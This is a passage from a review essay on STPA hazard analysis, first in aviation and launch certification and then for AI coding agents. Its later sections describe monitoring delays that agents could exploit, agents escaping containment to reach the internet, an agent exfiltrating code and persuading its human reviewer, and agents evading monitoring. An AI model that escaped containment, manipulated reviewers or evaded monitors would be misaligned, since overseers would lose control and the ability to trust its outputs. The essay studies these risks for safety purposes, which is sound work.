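STPA could help with the first row of that table, because it produces requirements and the reasons for them. The FAA has taught it alongside the standard methods in annual internal classes since 2017. Thomas and Van Houdt report that EASA has used it on aviation projects and in rulemaking. Several industry standards describe it, and manufacturers including Boeing and Embraer have used it.

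An applicant still cannot tell from this whether the FAA will accept an STPA. At the time of the 2024 evaluation, the FAA lacked guidance for companies preparing an STPA-based submission and sufficiently specific criteria for its own staff to review one. It also could not yet judge whether a supplier's analysts were competent. The May 2025 reissue still lists all these gaps. The SAE standard J3307 does not establish which regulatory requirements a compliant analysis would satisfy.

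In the clearest precedent, Embraer successfully proposed STPA as an alternative means of compliance for an aircraft's flight management system. STPA replaced ED-202A/DO-326A, which deals with security against deliberate interference. The case therefore shows that a regulator can accept STPA in place of an established process, but not that one would accept it in place of ARP 4761A.

Participants in the evaluation pointed out that a company that reports a new problem found by a new method may face a longer approval and scrutiny that its competitors avoid. L3Harris found its managers reluctant to change methods without government rules or guidance on STPA. But the regulator needs experience with real submissions before it can write good guidance. FAA staff therefore recommended that a joint team of regulators and manufacturers apply STPA to some real applications.

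Pšenička and colleagues, two of whom work for the Czech aircraft maker Aero Vodochody, propose a compromise for European military certification. They argue that STPA already meets the criteria that require qualitative analysis. For criteria that require numbers, they would add reliability block diagrams, which calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts, to selected loss scenarios. This is reasonable for a pump or a cable, but they acknowledge that it may give questionable results for software and people, which are the main reasons for using STPA.

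### Rules for machine learning

EASA has published detailed guidance for machine learning in a series of concept papers. The second issue, from March 2024, sorts applications by how much they leave to people. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 works in a team with one, and level 3, which the paper leaves for later, acts with much more independence. The paper replaces the broken part of the DO-178C chain with what EASA calls learning assurance. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the main demands would look roughly like this:

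| Subject | What the manufacturer would have to show |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The ranges of visibility, sun angle, distance and runway type in which the network is meant to work |
| Data | Accurate labels, examples that represent the whole domain, and a test set kept apart from the training set |
| Learning process | A documented choice of network and training settings, and evidence that performance will hold on new images |
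| Finished model | The same performance after engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer |
| Monitoring | A way to detect images from outside the domain, and recorded data for checking performance in service |

The guidance covers only networks that finish training before approval, which excludes learning in service. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, which EASA planned to cover in a later issue. It would therefore not apply to the delivery drone's network or the one planned for Have Leash, both trained by reinforcement learning. Much of the other flight research on learned control has also used reinforcement learning.

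A concept paper is not binding. In November 2025 EASA took a step towards rules by publishing a proposal on AI trustworthiness for public comment. It would give manufacturers specifications and accepted ways to meet them, again for systems that learn from data before they enter service. A second proposal is to follow on applying it in different fields of aviation.

The FAA's July 2024 roadmap is less specific. It is a plan for the agency's work, so it does not set out how much data a manufacturer needs, how to define an operational design domain or what to monitor. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, and treats the second as a separate and harder problem. It favours starting with low-risk uses and building on industry standards. Military Aerospace describes both agencies' guidance as still under development.

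Both agencies hope to build on ARP6983/ED-324, an industry standard from a joint committee that SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up in 2019. It is meant to fit between ARP 4754 and DO-178C. Engineers would write requirements for the data and the operational design domain, train the network, and then describe the finished model precisely enough for others to implement it. Its first edition is also limited to models trained in advance. Like the other SAE practices, it helps an applicant only once a regulator recognises it.

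All three documents call for evidence about the process, as DO-178C does. This is sensible, but much of the evidence depends on the operational design domain's list of conditions, which can be incomplete in the same way as STPA's context tables. A hazard analysis is still a better way for engineers to find missing conditions than looking at the data they already have, and this may be where STPA is most useful in approving a trained network.

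### Approving the design and the operation together

An operational design domain also blurs the legal distinction between an aircraft's design and its operation, which regulators approve under separate rules. Pilots are expected to avoid severe weather, and regulators address this through training and licences. If software has to avoid the weather instead, that task becomes part of the design.

Mbaye and colleagues argue that the two kinds of assurance need to be combined. Their example is an uncrewed aircraft on a disaster-response mission. Losing it over open country may hurt nobody, while losing it over a city could kill people on the ground. If analysts classed the loss as major in the first case and catastrophic in the second, the software would need level C for one mission and level A for the other. Rerouting the aircraft over a city would then require more rigorous development for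 software that had been finished years earlier.

The same aircraft might monitor a fire one week and deliver supplies the next, with different functions and hazards each time. Mbaye and colleagues propose using operational records, formal models of the aircraft's functions and simulations to revise the hazard assessment as the design develops. They also want designers to set requirements for recovering from trouble, which manufacturers have usually left to pilots. They credit STPA with covering the whole system, including its operators, but leave open how it should fit with functional hazard assessment. Their proposal identifies a real gap, but it is only a concept, and they would have to try it on an actual approval to show that it fills the gap.

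### Launch licences protect the public

The main limits in Part 450, the FAA's rules for launch and re-entry licences, are on the risk to people who have nothing to do with the launch. The expected number of casualties among the public must not exceed one per 10,000 launches, and the risk to any one member of the public must not exceed one in a million per launch. The rules do not limit the chance of losing the rocket or its payload.

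A rocket can therefore be unreliable and still get a licence. Suppose it fails on one flight in ten, mostly over the ocean, and each failure causes 0.0005 casualties on average. The expected number of casualties is 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00005 per launch, half the limit. If the rocket could reach a town and each failure caused 0.02 casualties on average, the expected number would be 0.002, or 20 times the limit. To meet the limit, the operator could make the rocket more reliable, choose another route, or add a flight safety system that ends the flight in time.

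Average risk can be low even when a rare failure would be disastrous, so Part 450 also bases requirements on the harm a failure would cause if it happened. When a foreseeable failure could cause more than 0.001 expected casualties, the operator generally needs to be able to end the flight. Above 0.01, the flight safety system must meet a stricter standard of 99.9 per cent design reliability at 95 per cent confidence. By the 3/n rule, showing this through trials alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. That is possible for a valve or a receiver on a test bench, but not for whole rockets, and Part 450 allows analysis and design evidence to contribute.

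Part 450 classifies software by how much control it has over a hazard to the public and how severe that hazard is. The rule covers software and data that could create a hazard by failing to operate, by operating in an unintended way, or by operating as intended. STPA is designed to find hazards of the last kind. On a plain reading, "data" would include the weights of a neural network.

The evidence needed for a learned controller depends on who must be protected. If a network steered an uncrewed rocket, its owner would not need to prove that the network always steers correctly. Analysts could assume that it fails often, as they do for new rockets, and put most of their effort into the flight safety system. This is run-time assurance with a fallback that no airliner can use, which is to destroy the vehicle.

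It also makes the mistaken destruction of a good rocket less important to the regulator. Part 450 mainly addresses failures to destroy a dangerous one. When officials mistakenly ended the Electron flight of 2017, Rocket Lab bore the loss. Debris from a mistaken termination still counts towards the public risk, but the lost mission does not. A company that wants to protect its payload has to set its own requirement for evidence that the termination system won't destroy a good rocket.

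### SMART

The FAA also uses AI itself. SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) combines about 200 streams of data, such as weather and planned flights, to predict congestion and suggest better schedules and routes. The FAA began limited use of SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026 and extended it to all 22 of the country's air route traffic control centres on 10 November. It also used SMART to monitor a Starship test flight and is considering AI for certification work, according to Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*.

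The FAA's safety argument depends on the control structure. The agency told MeriTalk, for *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, that its staff review every suggestion SMART makes and that local managers can reject them. SMART runs separately from the systems that controllers use to keep aircraft apart. This is a good reason to worry less about a wrong suggestion than about a wrong command to a stabilizer. But advice is still part of the control loop. If SMART suggested a plan that sent too many flights towards one sector and nobody questioned it, the controllers there would have to handle the extra traffic.

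The controllers' union said it took no part in the design, testing or introduction of SMART, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Members of Congress said they had heard that some front-line staff got only a few days' notice or none, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. An STPA team would want to know what those staff believe SMART can and cannot do.

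The published results concern efficiency. By 10 November, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, according to an FAA statement quoted in AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*. The total saving was 30 hours of flying time in 50 days. These figures do not show how many suggestions staff rejected, or how many they should have rejected.

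Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop departures nationwide. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor, because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Consistent with this, Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that excessive network traffic overwhelmed older equipment, and that investigators were looking at a faulty router or an installation problem.

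The stronger criticism is that the FAA expanded SMART before it had finished validating it. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote in a letter of 24 November that the expansion came 50 days into a validation period planned to last 90. At a hearing on 1 December, a member of Congress asked the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready. Bedford said that the project had its own safety officer and that SMART was separate from controllers' systems, but he named no benchmarks, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. The FAA would not readily accept the same answer from a manufacturer about aircraft software, because it expects applicants to state their requirements before they test against them.

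## Applications to general-purpose AI systems

Unlike aircraft makers, companies that build general-purpose AI mostly set their own safety requirements. Their products centre on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text, which people can ask to do almost any task involving writing or code. Developers call such a model an agent when it can also run commands and edit files over many steps. The companies publish safety frameworks stating which dangerous abilities they look for and how they will respond if they find them. Mylius (2025) points out in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that the frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic method for finding hazards.

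A few small teams have tried applying STPA and STAMP to general-purpose AI systems. Their studies of language models analyze generic or hypothetical companies on paper, and none provides evidence that the analysis prevented an accident.

### From narrow models to agents

Earlier studies examined AI systems built for a single task. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) analyses two such systems, one of which scores patients for their risk of misusing prescription drugs. Officials wanted the scores to prevent overdose deaths, but the analysts found that the model's actual target was drug diversion, meaning illegal distribution or misuse, and that pursuing this target could lead to deaths. Measuring the model's accuracy alone would have missed this, because a model can predict diversion perfectly without preventing overdose deaths. The team credits much of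 its success to a sociologist, and warns that the results of STPA depend more on who takes part than those of conventional methods do.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to a linear model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an insulin controller trained by reinforcement learning, and an image generator that artists use to plan videos. None of these is a language model, though the image generator is general-purpose. The four steps of STPA still applied, with some changes. For instance, the sepsis model only advises doctors, but if a hospital requires them to follow its advice, the model is in effect the controller. Analysts therefore have to draw the control structure for a particular way of using the system.

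Mylius analyzed a language-model agent that helps with research at a hypothetical company. The agent can use internal files and the web, and may or may not be trustworthy. The set-up comes from a published sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The danger is that the agent sends the company's secret code to outsiders. Mylius listed six losses, drew on a list of 18 hazards, and worked through one loss and one hazard. His four loss scenarios range from an ordinary software bug to the agent persuading a human reviewer to approve its work. He concedes that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

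### A control structure for a coding agent

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, modelled a generic AI company whose engineers use a coding agent. They reconstructed its safeguards from public documents, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI. The control structure has three controllers and, at the bottom, the company's codebase:

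| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security oversight | The agent | Shut down a running copy of the agent; replace its output with a trusted model's | Logs, and sessions that automated monitors have flagged |
| Software engineer | The agent | Give instructions by chat; change permissions; shut down a running copy | The agent's replies and code |
| Coding agent | The codebase | Write code; run commands | Existing code and the results of its commands |

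The engineer is also a controlled process in this structure, but the table of unsafe control actions includes no commands to the engineer, such as an order to stop using the agent for some task.

One chain through the analysis runs like this:

- *Loss:* People lose control over the company's internal infrastructure or codebase.
- *Hazard:* The safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use.
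- *Constraint:* The safeguards must always match or exceed them. If the model outgrows the safeguards, the company must notice and either improve them or restrict the model.
- *Unsafe control action:* Oversight staff shut the agent down too late, after it has already produced something dangerous.

A hazard can arise suddenly when a company switches to a more capable model while its monitors are still tuned to the old one. Ariane 5 had a similar problem because it reused software from Ariane 4.

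Carlucci and colleagues explain the late shutdown with short general causes, such as "procedural delay" and "feedback missing or delayed". These are the single causes that the STPA handbook warns against. Mylius has a complete scenario for almost the same command:

In the late shutdown scenario, the company's safety team detects the agent trying to send code outside the company. The protocol calls for a shutdown, but the research managers object because the agent is in the middle of high-priority research. The safety team has no authority to overrule them and wrongly believes the agent can safely finish the job under closer monitoring. The people deciding underestimate the harm of a leak compared with that of a delay. The agent keeps running and the code gets out, and staff now have a precedent for putting business ahead of the protocol.

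The safety team had correct feedback in time, so a better monitor would not have helped. Testing the model by itself would not have helped either. An obvious remedy is to give the safety team authority in advance to stop the agent without anyone's consent, much as a launch safety officer can end a flight.

Late feedback is a different problem. In the sources that Carlucci and colleagues used, a person reviews a flagged interaction about 30 minutes after it ends. An agent that issued a command every ten seconds would issue 180 more in that time. Their proposed constraint is to slow the agent down or hold back its output until the reviewers catch up. (Some companies also use automatic filters that block single actions at once, but only for the most autonomous uses.)

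The tables need another review. They omit the link between the late shutdown and the hazard it fits best, which is that the agent acts faster than its overseers can intervene. They also link the needless shutdown of a normal agent to mismatched safeguards, a hazard it would not cause.

### Missing owners and gradual drift

Carlucci and colleagues also tried two other methods. In one, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, an offshoot of STAMP, analysts start from a written plan for a system and identify who is responsible for each control. AI companies publish no such plan, so the researchers assembled one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They found four duties with no named owner: maintaining the policy on what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model that has lost people's confidence, and reporting incidents to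 the regulator. The researchers acknowledge that the companies may well have assigned these duties internally, but outsiders cannot check.

They add that the public documents name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can restrict it. This conflicts with their own table, which lists an executive safety officer whose decisions can restrict the scope of deployment. The documents seem instead to name nobody responsible for an emergency pause, which is still a serious gap.

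The Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which does not come from STAMP, examines how ordinary variations in everyday work can combine into an accident even when nobody has failed. In one of the four patterns the team found, staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and review more and more code in the same number of hours. Each step is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and weaken several safeguards at once. Leveson described this drift at Bhopal. The team does not know whether it is happening at any AI company, because the method relies on watching people work and they had only documents.

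### What "loss of control" means

People use "loss of control" for anything from a chatbot ignoring an instruction to the end of human power over the world. In STAMP's terms, almost every accident is a loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses this view to make the concern more specific. It examines which features of AI could make each element of a control loop inadequate: the controller's decision rule, its process model, the controlled process, the sensors, the actuators and the delays. An AI system can be the controller, the controlled process, or both.

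Barrett and colleagues consider only one simple kind of loop during operation. They have not fully dealt with groups of agents, systems that improve themselves, or systems without a single controller, which include some of the cases that worry AI researchers most. They also set aside alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its designers intend. They write that it is an open question whether the approach would work for AI as capable as people across all kinds of tasks.

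Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control more narrowly, as the point when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes a company's AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. The time limit makes this definition more useful, because a company can rehearse a shutdown and measure how long it takes. They treat loss of control as a loss in its own right, while others treat it as a hazard, which requires the analyst to say who would then be hurt.

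Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this agenda in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They want engineers to apply safety science to AI systems in use now. They think talk of disasters from hypothetical future AI distracts from how risk arises in real organisations.

### A false belief about isolation

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI reported that agents had got around restrictions meant to contain them. Carlucci and colleagues, who cite these reports, note that in some of Anthropic's cases the model gained access to the internet. In STAMP's terms, the people running such an agent have a process model in which its environment is sealed off, so they reasonably let it attempt things that would be harmless if that were true. The Tu-204's software also acted on a wrong process model at Moscow. The agent's process model can be wrong too. If its instructions describe an exercise, it may treat a real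 outside system as part of the exercise. An investigator using CAST would ask who was responsible for checking the isolation and what feedback would have shown them that it had failed. Carlucci and colleagues treat these escapes as a known limitation of the safeguards and do not investigate them individually.

### How a general-purpose model differs from an aircraft

Carlucci and colleagues report that they could apply STPA in its standard form. That is believable for the diagram and the commands, since a codebase can be a controlled process just as a stabilizer can. But they require oversight to be faster than the agent without giving a way to calculate how fast it must be, so an engineer could not use this constraint to build a filter like the one on the X-62A. Engineers can calculate how much room a wingman needs to stop its approach because aircraft obey equations of motion, but nobody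 has an equation for how many changes an agent can make before people can no longer undo them.

The list of losses is harder to agree on. Everyone counts a crash as a loss, but people disagree about which effects of AI are harmful at all. STPA can include disputed losses, and *From Silos to Systems* lists "loss of creativity" and "loss of diversity" for the image generator. Kroll and colleagues ask whether such harms lose some of their meaning when engineers restate them as hazards. STPA also doesn't specify whose losses count. All six of Mylius's losses are the AI company's, and the six in the Carlucci study are also defined from the company's side. They include damage to reputation, lost revenue and legal trouble, but not the death or injury of anyone outside the company. Mylius says that a full analysis might add other stakeholders, while Carlucci and colleagues argue that mixing the company's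 losses with society's would make the analysis too diffuse. An analysis limited to the company's losses could miss dangers that affect only outsiders at every later step.

General-purpose models also have no natural operational design domain. The maker of a runway detector can state the range of visibility and sun angles it is designed for, but a language model accepts any request. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon draw the system boundary around one use, such as making and publishing a storyboard, where people control the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish. This works for that use, but users keep finding new ones. One of Carlucci and colleagues' constraints forbids giving the model a task outside its "validated operational profile". This assumes that such a profile exists, but no one has one for a model that people use for all kinds of tasks, unless the company restricts what the model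 may do.

The capabilities of a general-purpose AI system change with each new version, and Rismani, Dobbe and Moon regard this as a source of hazards that traditional STPA does not typically consider. This criticism is a little unfair, because MCAS also changed between revisions, and an STPA team that repeated its analysis could have caught the change. Mylius argues that the control structure makes it easier to update the analysis, because it shows which commands a change affects. The main difficulty is finding out what has changed, since a company that replaces its model has to test the new one to learn what it can do, whereas Boeing's engineers had written down the new low-speed values. STPA can adapt to this if the company tests the model and updates the analysis before its own staff start using it, though Carlucci and colleagues warn that staff may get the model before that work is done.

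The hardest difference is that an agent, unlike a fuel gauge, may respond to being supervised. A language model can read about its own safeguards and write the explanation that its reviewer will rely on. Carlucci and colleagues accept that their drift analysis would not cover an agent that deliberately evades monitoring, because the method relies on the assumption that everyone is doing their best. STPA does not need that assumption, and Mylius treats "the agent will not try to influence the reviewer" as a belief that could be false.

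Aircraft instruments measure the effects of the controller's commands, but much of the feedback about a coding agent is text that the agent wrote itself. The monitor reading that text may be a similar model with similar weaknesses. STPA can show that the company needs feedback from a source the agent cannot influence, but it cannot provide that source.

### Mistaking the analysis for safety

Kroll and colleagues are sympathetic to STAMP, which gives their main caution more weight. They write that an analysis is valid only within the scope its analysts choose, and that the more detailed it is, the greater the risk that people will assume a system is safe because it passed. The Carlucci study lists eight hazards, 24 constraints and 35 general types of loss scenario, and a company could easily present such a document as a safety certificate. Its researchers, however, call their findings candidates,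 decline to rank them, and say that only a company's internal data could confirm them.

Kroll and colleagues also leave open whether STAMP's usefulness will carry over to trained systems. Mylius's most practical evidence comes from Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of an online service. Google reported that catching these defects earlier would likely have prevented at least four major incidents, but this is a hindsight judgement about service failures rather than AI.

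Mylius recommends a similar trial at an AI company. One or two people would analyse a single threat, compare their findings with those of the company's existing methods, and record the cost. They could also check their scenarios against the company's own incident records, which was not possible in the published studies.

He also expects language models to take over part of the work, which would make the analysis cheaper. Carlucci and colleagues have already used one model to draft about 250 loss scenarios and another copy of it to sort them into types, and they checked the output by hand. But if a company used its model to list that model's own dangers, the system under evaluation would influence the criteria for evaluating it, which is one of the eight hazards in their study.
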